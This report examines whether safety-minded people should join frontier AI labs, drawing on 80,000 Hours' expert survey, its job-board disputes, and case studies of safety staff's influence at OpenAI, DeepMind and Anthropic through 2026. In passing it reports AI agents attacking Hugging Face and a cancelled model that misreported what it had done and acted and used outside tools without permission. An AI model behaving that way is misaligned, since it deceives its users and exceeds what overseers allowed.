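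The answers are better evidence of what the arguments were than of how many experts accepted them. Three of the eleven experts who answered opposed capabilities work almost completely. Opponents would make up 3 of the 22 experts asked (14%) if none of those who didn't answer agreed with them, and 14 of the 22 (64%) if all of them did. Readers can't tell which experts worked at a lab or owned shares in one. The question was about jobs that advance capabilities, not about safety teams, so an expert could oppose capabilities work and still recommend joining a lab's alignment team, as one of the three opponents did.

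### Almost never

80,000 Hours numbered the experts, and the three opponents were Experts 3, 5 and 9. Expert 3 thought humanity would probably kill itself if it built AGI well before it knew how to aim it, because nobody could stop the most wrongly optimistic team from switching its AGI on. Expert 3 thought this danger far outweighed whatever a capabilities researcher learned or taught their colleagues. Expert 3 also raised a drawback the other experts left out. If conscientious people all refused capabilities work until there was a better plan for alignment, their refusal would influence the field, and each person who takes such a job weakens that influence.

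Expert 5 objected most to anything that draws more people and money into AI, such as publishing advances, releasing models, giving exciting demonstrations and making AI companies look profitable. The expert said people who needed a job in AI could work at a company that kept its research closed and didn't push the frontier. Ideally, they would get a clear statement that the research would stay closed, and avoid colleagues who would be sad about not publishing.

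Expert 9 thought alignment was unlikely to be solved before the first AGI, so any slowdown would help. The expert also thought that capabilities teams were probably doing harm, even at companies that talked a lot about safety, and that alignment teams were probably doing good, even at labs that people often criticised.

Even these three allowed exceptions. Expert 3 accepted capabilities research that followed necessarily from the slowest parts of alignment research, if a careful team kept it private. Expert 9 accepted that much of the most promising alignment work also advances capabilities, but thought capabilities work rarely advances alignment.

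### It depends on the work

Expert 7 said that with so little time left, people should be sceptical of capabilities research by default, though some was worth doing if it had some other large benefit.

Expert 2, who was almost as brief, defended safety research closely tied to capabilities, but not ordinary capabilities jobs. The expert particularly defended work on amplification, in which an AI learns to imitate what a person can do with help from other AIs. Expert 2 thought a complete solution would need this mixed research as well as the purer kinds of safety work that people in EA were often told to stick to.

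Expert 4 listed six considerations of similar weight and advised against being confident in any answer. Faster progress leaves less time for research and for careful people to be promoted. It may also mean fewer organisations are building AGI at the most dangerous moment. Its effect on international politics could be good or bad.

Expert 6, who gave the most detailed answer, thought the word "capabilities" told you little about whether a project was good. Expert 6 worried about work that removes obstacles to AGI, mainly by making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world. Examples are better model designs, better methods of adjusting the parameters, arithmetic with fewer digits, and better hardware. Expert 6 thought published work of this kind was probably harmful, though not obviously so. Making an existing model follow instructions was less worrying, because it doesn't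 teach the model much more about the world. Expert 6 wanted researchers to consult others before starting safety projects that also removed such obstacles, but expected most of these projects to go ahead.

Expert 1 came close to supporting these jobs. They wished the labs would slow down, but said that people early in their careers should probably join one if they could get in and would enjoy it. They thought the value of what a junior employee learned would outweigh the harm they did. Expert 1 would have reconsidered if convinced that a month of faster capabilities progress did much more harm than a month of faster alignment research did good.

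### Yes, with conditions

Expert 8 thought the line between safety and capabilities was often too blurred to guide career choices. A few years earlier, many people had considered interpretability and the alignment of existing models peripheral to AGI safety, but they had since come to see both as good long-term bets. Expert 8 expected the same to happen to some topics then considered capabilities work, including security and systems that keep learning after training. Expert 8 therefore thought people worried about AI should spread out across machine learning, where they could also influence other researchers. Even a pure gain in safety, Expert 8 added, can be dangerous if it hides signs of a deeper problem or leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

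Expert 10 agreed that speeding up AI was bad, but thought that one engineer did little harm and could easily outweigh it by learning, making contacts and strengthening an organisation that did good safety work. This depended on employees paying attention to what the company did, asking for its reasons and objecting when they were uncomfortable. The expert thought they should spend at least 95% of their working time doing their jobs well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer.

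Expert 11 thought existential risk depended mainly on whether the first two to five labs to build transformative AI could deal with one another and the public in good faith. Those labs would have to agree on and enforce norms to keep many smaller labs from doing something rash. The expert therefore thought that working on capabilities at a large lab was probably good if the person doing it improved these relationships.

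Expert 11 offered a numerical test. Suppose lab A fears that lab B will turn against it if B builds transformative AI first. An employee makes a "1% good-faith contribution" by reducing A's estimate of that probability by 1%, without deceiving anyone. Expert 11 thought this would be enough to justify the job, while 0.1% might be too little. The expert also said that people who couldn't judge their own effect should stay out of capabilities research, and that someone who had an insight that would bring AGI six months closer probably shouldn't tell their employer.

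The test is stricter than it sounds. If A's estimate starts at 50% and each successful employee lowers it by one percentage point, fifty employees reduce it to zero. Even if each lowers it by only a hundredth of what remains, fifty reduce it to about 30%. Large labs employ many more than fifty researchers, so most of their researchers can't be contributing this much.

### What divided them

Some of the disagreement was about how hard alignment is and what extra time is worth. Expert 3 believed that some of the problems would take many years of sequential work, even with an AGI to study. Expert 8 thought that losing time now mattered little for safety compared with being well placed near the end. Expert 9 knew of people, some of them close to EA, who considered alignment an engineering problem that better models would make easier. Expert 9 called it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI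 on that basis.

They also disagreed about how much one researcher matters. Expert 8 estimated a person's share of progress from the number of authors at a conference. Expert 9 replied, in effect, that talent is so concentrated that the best researchers account for much of the progress, so each of them who chose safety over capabilities would both slow capabilities and speed up safety. Both can be right, since expert 8 was describing an average researcher and expert 9 an exceptional one. But this weakens expert 10's position, because an employee who becomes a high performer to gain influence also speeds up AI more, and so does more harm than expert 10 assumed.

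Trust in the labs mattered too. Expert 3 expected that labs promising to stop publishing "when it matters" would leave a trail of clues before they did, perhaps because they needed to publish to hire. Expert 11 thought staff could make labs trust one another more. None of the eleven offered much evidence about how labs had behaved, though some was available by then from OpenAI and Google.

### Rules for people who take the job

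The experts agreed more about how to do a capabilities job than about whether to take one. Several wanted researchers to be careful about publishing. Expert 5 put it most bluntly: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Expert 6 thought secrecy could sometimes remove the harm entirely, but warned that it could fail and that it kept useful results from other alignment researchers.

The advice also depended on seniority. Expert 1 recommended junior technical jobs for learning, but warned against fundraising or generating hype for a lab, which is usually senior work and speeds up AI while teaching little that is useful for safety. Expert 4 would have supported a very senior job for someone who planned to lobby for safety from within, but not a junior one. Together, their advice favours people who are learning and people with real power. Staying on is hardest to justify for an experienced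 engineer who is very good at building models but has no say in what the lab does with them.

Besides keeping friends who worry about AI, employees needed to be able to leave. Expert 10 wanted them to keep asking themselves whether they still could, both financially and psychologically. Expert 6 told students to choose whichever project would teach them the most, since the vast majority of student projects don't end up mattering very much.

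### The June 2023 review

80,000 Hours used these answers and a second survey in its June 2023 review of jobs at leading AI labs. Some of the experts' rules reappear there almost word for word. Expert 6's list of ways to make training more efficient became a list of work to avoid unless you felt "awesome" about the lab, and the review also includes expert 10's advice about high performers and being able to leave.

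In its review, 80,000 Hours gave the overall recommendation "it's complicated". It described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety", and thought any or all of them might be balancing success and caution well, though it wasn't sure. It considered advancing capabilities "probably harmful" overall, but thought many jobs that did so, especially junior ones, might do no harm. For someone early in their career, it thought the skills and contacts probably mattered more than the work itself. 80,000 Hours guessed that it was right to sometimes recommend jobs that could do harm by advancing capabilities, but said it could easily change its mind.

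One reader asked how to choose between the labs and encouraged 80,000 Hours to be more opinionated. It replied that it had no confident view beyond thinking that those three took existential risk more seriously than others. Whether an engineer should help to train larger models depended on whether the lab was a force for good, and the advice left readers to work that out for themselves.

### The 2024 update

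80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to revise the review because the past year's events had made it more concerned about these jobs. It also wanted to explain why it still thought some people should take them. The new version came out on 30 August.

Most of the events involved OpenAI. The board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. During the dispute he seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission wouldn't bind them. In spring 2024, several senior people left OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. The company had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly didn't deliver it. Around the same time, the public learned about the company's exit agreements.

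The recommendation was still "it's complicated", but much of the advice had changed:

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The labs | Three seem reasonably inclined towards safety | Three have expressed concern about catastrophe; specific warnings about OpenAI |
| Jobs to avoid unless you trust the lab | Making training more efficient, marketing, commercialisation, fundraising | Most jobs, including product, design, sales, HR and operations |
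| Influencing the lab | One of the main advantages | A bonus, but probably not a big reason to join |
| "Someone else would do it anyway" | No discussion | A weak argument |
| Working elsewhere | A doctorate, big technology companies, startups | Government institutes, think tanks, nonprofits, universities, less dangerous AI companies |

The most important change was to the advice's starting assumption about jobs at these companies. In 2023 it was that many might be fine, and readers should look out for the harmful ones. In 2024 it was that the overwhelming majority probably sped up progress towards dangerous systems, with safety, security and some policy jobs as the main exceptions.

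In the update, 80,000 Hours also advised applicants to trust a company's costly actions, such as big investments, more than what its staff said, because employees were mostly honest but companies tended to hire people who believed in their decisions. It had heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles. It disclosed its own conflict of interest in a footnote about an article it recommended by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and his wife owned shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

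Some readers thought it was still too permissive. One quoted Zvi Mowshowitz from 80,000 Hours' own podcast. Mowshowitz accepted joining a lab's safety team after checking that the team's work was genuine. But for anyone who shared his view of the danger, he said, taking a job that advanced capabilities at OpenAI or DeepMind for the sake of one's career or influence was "indefensible and insane". He added that people could learn about AI in plenty of other places.

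Others doubted that a new employee could become part of a company's "conscience", as the update suggested. One reader had reported a bullying manager at News Corporation at 23, after colleagues refused to get involved. The company fired the manager, but the reader called reporting the bullying the hardest thing they had ever done and quit straight afterwards. A second reader had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute, then faced intimidating meetings with HR and did not speak up again. Both had won something, in disputes much simpler than whether to release a model. The second reader concluded that changing a company from within takes a very strong will and can only work if it is one of your main goals in joining.

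### Should OpenAI be on the job board?

Many people who had not read the review's warnings saw the labs listed on 80,000 Hours' job board. Remmelt, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, had complained about these listings by email in May 2023 and publicly in February 2024. Each time, staff removed one listing and otherwise defended the practice. In February 2024 a staff member wrote that even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best career step for some readers.

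On 3 July 2024, Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, asked 80,000 Hours to go further and stop listing OpenAI's jobs. Raemon cited the company's broken promise of computing power, its exit agreements, former employees' doubts about its safety culture, and evidence that Altman had misled OpenAI's board. Raemon thought a few people might still do good there, but they would need to know the company well and resist a lot of pressure, and a job board was a poor way to find them. Raemon didn't object to articles that set out the considerations. Raemon also thought Anthropic's jobs shouldn't be listed, but found that case less clear.

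Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety. But he saw a listing as a recommendation of the job, not the employer. About a month earlier, he had cut OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. He thought preventing the theft of OpenAI's models was good for the world even if the company was reckless, and that a safety researcher could do important work there even if the capabilities staff had all the power.

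Raemon asked Conor Barnes how he would know if OpenAI was calling ordinary product work "alignment". One of the listed jobs was for an alignment researcher who wanted to extend what the best language models could do, and Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that this was really a capabilities job. Barnes didn't expect the team descriptions to be straightforward lies. He said he would stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it changed its stated goal to put less emphasis on safety.

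Let *q* be the chance that a job labelled "safety" really is one, *g* the good that a recruit does if it is, and *h* the harm if it isn't. Advertising the job does good on average when

*qg* > (1 − *q*)*h*

With Raemon's 60%, *q* is 0.4, so the good done by a recruit to a genuine job would have to be more than 1.5 times the harm done by a recruit to a mislabelled one. If *q* were 0.9, an invented figure, the good would have to be more than a ninth of the harm.

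Another commenter, Elizabeth, argued that OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world, and anyone well suited to safety work there already knew it was hiring. The board would mostly affect people who were undecided, by making the job look respectable. If she was right, the people it sent to OpenAI would do less good than the average safety recruit, and perhaps more harm. Jeff Kaufman, who thought the board should list impactful jobs even at bad employers, accepted that advertising OpenAI's safety jobs might have little value. Security jobs were different, since a good security engineer might not think of applying to OpenAI.

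Much of the thread was about whether a listing is an endorsement. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought many people would take it as one despite any small print, and proposed separate sections for employers that 80,000 Hours endorsed and for jobs that might be good despite the employer. He offered to reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% of the board's readers saw a listing as an endorsement, but nobody in the thread had such a survey. Oliver Habryka compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which has to be able to give bad ratings. He drafted a notice likening a job at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company to reduce the harm it does.

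Conor Barnes used milder wording. By 5 July the listings carried a statement that 80,000 Hours didn't necessarily recommend other jobs at OpenAI. On 8 August he changed "recommend specific positions" to "post specific opportunities", linked to "concerns about doing harm" instead of "considerations", and mentioned concerns about OpenAI's HR practices. Raemon called the changes an improvement.

80,000 Hours kept OpenAI on its job board, but it had already done part of what the critics wanted before Raemon posted. In 2021 a forum user had suggested that people stop endorsing OpenAI's non-safety jobs. 80,000 Hours stopped advertising most of them in mid-2024, after the resignations and the news about the exit agreements. Remmelt complained that this came three years after the first group of safety researchers had left.

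### The advice in late 2026

By August 2026, the job board had similar limits for other labs. It listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, and 80,000 Hours marked both labs as "AI safety, policy & security roles only". OpenAI still had an entry.

80,000 Hours also made reducing the risk from AI its priority, a decision it described as a bet that might not pay off. In July 2026 it stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) attributes the change to AI improving faster that year than the writer expected. With fewer jobs in other fields on the board, 80,000 Hours' advice about which AI jobs are harmful matters more.

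That advice had hardly changed in two years. In September 2026 the review by 80,000 Hours still said "it's complicated". It had added a mention of OpenAI's legal fight to end the nonprofit's direct control of the company, and links to newer material such as Joe Carlsmith's essay on joining Anthropic. But its list of leading companies was from summer 2024, and its safety ranking, which put Anthropic first, was from about the same time. It didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, or that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Both facts would help readers decide which company to trust, a decision the review largely leaves to them.

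The options for AI careers had widened. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed nine, including advocacy, grantmaking, security and work related to China. Some of these can lead to a job at a lab, but most don't require one.

A month later Bengio told safety-minded staff at these companies to leave. 80,000 Hours was still advertising safety jobs there, and it wanted people already at the companies to use their positions while they had them. In *What should you do next?*, a 2026 guide that accompanies a video about OpenAI, it tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. In the first, current employees objected to the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. The other two are Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, who did the work the guide praises after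 they had left.

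## Whether safety staff changed what the labs did, 2020–2026

Telling safety staff to use their influence is good advice only if labs sometimes do what those staff want. In 2017, Open Philanthropy bet on a board seat as a way to influence a lab. For this to work, it had to get inside the lab, get information, gain trust, have a say in decisions, and finally bring about a safer decision than the lab would have made anyway. By late 2026, there were enough recorded decisions to give some idea of which of these steps fail.

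### Two attempts to control the company

In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure. One idea was a structure that nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The founders had about as much standing as employees can have, but Google owned the company. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis told his staff that the talks were over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

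Google may not have been thinking about safety at all. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and a parent company covering losses that large has an obvious reason to keep control of the results. When Google merged its AI groups in 2023, it put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, which gave him a great deal of say over what Google builds. He still can't overrule Google, a power DeepMind's founders had wanted.

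OpenAI's directors did have that kind of power on paper, since the nonprofit's board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 its six members were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo. On 17 November the four members other than Altman and Brockman removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors had lacked information they needed long before they voted.

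Altman's dismissal from OpenAI lasted five days. Brockman quit, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the employees' letter. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. This was the most successful threat to quit at any lab, and it restored a chief executive whom safety-minded directors had dismissed. Safety researchers had hoped that such threats would give them bargaining power.

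Many employees also stood to lose money, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had explained their decision so little that even a researcher worried about safety had few grounds for siding with them. It also isn't clear that the dispute was about safety. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for part of that week, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events in 2024 blamed a breakdown of trust and ruled out concern about the pace of development. So nobody knows how the staff would have reacted if the board had tried to stop a particular dangerous model. But the legal right to fire the chief executive clearly gives a board much less power when the staff and the main investor can carry on somewhere else.

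### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge of its new Superalignment team and gave them four years to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. It promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The pledge was less generous than it sounded, because a fixed amount of computing power would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as that total grew. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and doubled its total every year, 20 units would be 20% of the total at first, 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. Even so, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team had never come close to getting its share. About half a dozen people familiar with the matter told him that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

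The team had a public promise of chips, and one of its leaders, Sutskever, was a co-founder, the chief scientist and, until that November, a director. But other managers controlled the allocation, ChatGPT's customers also needed chips, and Sutskever lost most of his power when Altman returned. These are ordinary reasons to refuse a request and do not imply hostility to safety, but the promise was supposed to protect the research from them and did not.

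Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and the company broke up their team and moved its work into other groups. Two weeks after the resignations, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member. In September Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, became chair of the committee, which could delay releases. The resignations may have helped to bring this about, but the board was also under pressure from the scandal over non-disparagement terms, which came in May too.

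### Anthropic takes back a promise

Anthropic made a much firmer commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The company would stop training more powerful models if it couldn't have the necessary safeguards ready in time. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. In the new version of the policy, it promised regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals, and left the most demanding precautions as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors raced ahead.

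Critics cite this as a failure of inside influence, but it is hard to say whose influence failed, because people who had worried about AI for a decade made the change. Dario Amodei ran the company, and Holden Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board in 2017, worked on the revision and defended it in public. They had information, trust and control, and they used their control to remove a restraint. Others who were just as worried thought this was a serious mistake. Someone who joins a lab to make it safer may find that the safety-minded people already in charge disagree with them about what that requires.

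One argument for the change is that a company that would break its promise under pressure is more honest if it withdraws the promise beforehand. Anthropic has also kept restricting models without the promise, as in its limited release of Mythos, which Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares with OpenAI's later caution. But the old promise was meant for times when stopping would be expensive, which is when a company most needs a rule it can't easily reinterpret.

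OpenAI's revised safety framework has a similar exception. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). At both companies, then, how much a safety team can insist on depends partly on how careful competitors are.

### OpenAI slows down

The best evidence that safety staff influenced a lab from the inside comes from OpenAI in the second half of 2026. Its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems, given only a general goal.

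This finding mattered because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company planned to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet the stricter security requirements.

Eleven days later OpenAI went further. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It began to require automated monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models used tools, and estimated that this would take additional computing power equal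 to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. The Superalignment team had never received its promised 20%, though that was a share of a much larger total.

The changes were expensive and customers couldn't see some of them, which makes them better evidence of safety staff's influence than a delayed product. A company might hold back a bad chatbot to protect its sales, but it gains no customers by keeping a training run on hold. But OpenAI also had its own computers to protect, and any company would tighten its security after an attack like the one in July. OpenAI admitted that before the attack it had not monitored all training runs in which models used tools. Safety staff may have asked for this monitoring earlier and been refused, or they may have missed the danger themselves, and OpenAI's account doesn't make clear which.

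Some staff had already left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a real effort and that more researchers would have left without the pause. If he was right, staff influenced the decision partly because they could leave. Toner, who had lost her board seat in 2023 partly because staff threatened to leave, called the pause a positive sign.

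That same week, Anthropic said in a 186-page report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. It kept going, while the other company, which had a weaker reputation for safety, stopped for two weeks. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's precautions were better or its standard was lower.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It called the model its first to reach the Critical level, and wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. At first only businesses could use the model, so that they could fix their own weaknesses. The safety work seems to have changed how OpenAI released the model and delayed the release by a few weeks. In July 2025, OpenAI had similarly announced an indefinite delay, which lasted less than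 a month, to a model that anyone would be able to download. Aidan Clark, who led that project, wanted more time to make sure it was a model "we're proud of along every axis", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems,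 said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

In this case every step seems to have worked. Safety staff had access to the model before its release, they measured the right things, managers believed them, and OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away. Under the framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's committee oversees the result. Nobody has published what that group recommended about GPT-6.1 Astra, so it isn't clear whether the leadership followed the group's advice or decided against the launch on its own.

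OpenAI also had other reasons to cancel. An agent that lies about its work and does things nobody asked for is a bad product. It was also a legal risk for OpenAI, whose agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. It also faced outside pressure. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) connects the decision with a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up.

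The safety staff still mattered. Somebody had to design the tests that caught the deception, and a company without those tests might have shipped the model and learned about the deception from its users. But the safety staff were pushing for something OpenAI had several reasons to do. A harder test of their influence would be a model that was safe enough to sell and made users happy but still worried the alignment team.

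OpenAI replaced the cancelled model with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. This is plausible, given the cost of the monitoring, but OpenAI was about to seek public investors and also stood to benefit from looking careful. It would help to know how long each release would have taken under the old requirements, and which delays came from safety checks rather than ordinary engineering.

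### Two people who left

Jacob Coxon had little chance to influence Anthropic before he resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He worked on pretraining, not safety, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he had moved there from OpenAI only in July. He had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. As Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, and that private companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to build such systems. He didn't accuse either company of faking its safety work.

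His resignation is better evidence about the effect of leaving a lab. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he reached more than 100 million people overnight. Leike's resignation post reached about 6 million in 2024, by paddo's count, although Leike was far more senior and had led the work he was complaining about. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, reached about 1 million.

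paddo thought Coxon's warning spread because people still at the labs confirmed it, above all Evan Hubinger. This is partly a matter of timing, since Hubinger replied within a day and the audience was already enormous by then. But his reply surely made the warning harder to dismiss. Hubinger could vouch for Coxon only because he had stayed, and he might never have said it so publicly if Coxon hadn't left. The usual argument treats staying and leaving as alternatives, and here one made the other more effective.

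Company leaders voiced some agreement with Coxon, but the companies conceded much less. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei's essay on pacing AI, published the day before, said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra 20 days after Coxon's post. The public alarm may have contributed, but the model's test results are enough to explain the cancellation.

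David Robinson's account is better evidence about influence because he had much longer to try to change OpenAI. He spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted rigour closer to that of a nuclear plant.

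Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, which he argued guarantees occasional failures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his warning that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, but Robinson had not disputed that. The pause in August fits his description well, because OpenAI introduced its strictest monitoring after its agents had attacked someone.

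His job also shows how a person can know a lot about a launch without having the power to stop it. A safety report tells the public what the company tested and found, and its author sees nearly everything that matters about the launch. Robinson may have had more say in private than his title suggests, and he may have judged the culture partly by the disputes he lost. He published his essay five days after OpenAI announced that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so even that decision didn't persuade him that the culture was sound.

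### What outsiders don't hear about

Safety researchers who leave a lab in frustration often explain why. A researcher who persuades a manager to add a test, or to drop a risky project early on, has no reason to announce it and may have signed an agreement not to. Suppose safety staff at a lab have 100 disputes with management and win 70 of them. If outsiders hear about 10% of the wins and 60% of the losses, they will hear of 7 wins and 18 losses and think the staff lose 72% of the time, when the actual figure is 30%.

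The numbers are invented, and the bias can also go in the opposite direction. A lab's press office publicizes delays that make the lab look responsible, including some that would have happened anyway. Employees who lost an argument and stayed have good reasons to keep quiet. Some disputes also matter more than others. Staff might win 70 arguments about tests but lose the one about whether to build the model.

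A lab could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the advice its safety group gave on each major release and how the leadership responded, leaving out sensitive details. Outsiders could then count how often the leadership overruled the group. Without such a record, the most informative evidence is decisions that cost a lab money and didn't improve its products, and there are few of them.

### Where the chain breaks

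The table gives a rough judgment of each link in the cases with enough evidence. "Partly" means the link held only for a while or only on paper.

| | Entry | Information | Trust | A say | Safer decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's independence, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Superalignment, 2023–2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
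| Anthropic's pause promise, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| OpenAI's August pause, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, for weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Robinson at OpenAI, 2023–2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Not enough for him |

People worried about safety got into the lab in every case, though this is partly because nobody writes about a dispute inside a lab that the worried person never joined. Staff nearly always had the information they needed, but the outside directors did not, because they depended on the chief executive to tell them things. The greater problems were getting the power to decide and using it effectively. Safety staff could usually advise, but only the OpenAI board and Anthropic's leaders could decide. The board couldn't make its decision last, and Anthropic's leaders concluded that competition made their own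 restraint pointless.

When the last link held, the company had just had a public failure, a written rule specified what it had to do, or the dangerous behaviour also made the product worse. The August 2026 case met the first two conditions, and the GPT-6.1 Astra case met at least the first and third. There is no clear case in which safety staff stopped a popular, profitable model for reasons that only they found convincing.

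This affects how much another safety hire would help. With invented probabilities of 0.95 for entry, 0.9 for information, 0.7 for trust, 0.4 for a say in decisions and 0.4 for a safer decision, all five steps would succeed about 9.6% of the time. Making entry certain would raise this only to about 10.1%, while raising the chance of a say from 0.4 to 0.8 would double it to about 19%. If the real weak points are similar, a lab's safety staff would gain more from the right to block a training run than from more colleagues who can only advise.

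*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. If the company couldn't proceed without one, the people who write and check the documents could gain a right to hold up a run by refusing to sign. In September these were still early guidelines, and OpenAI had not said who would decide whether a safety case was good enough.
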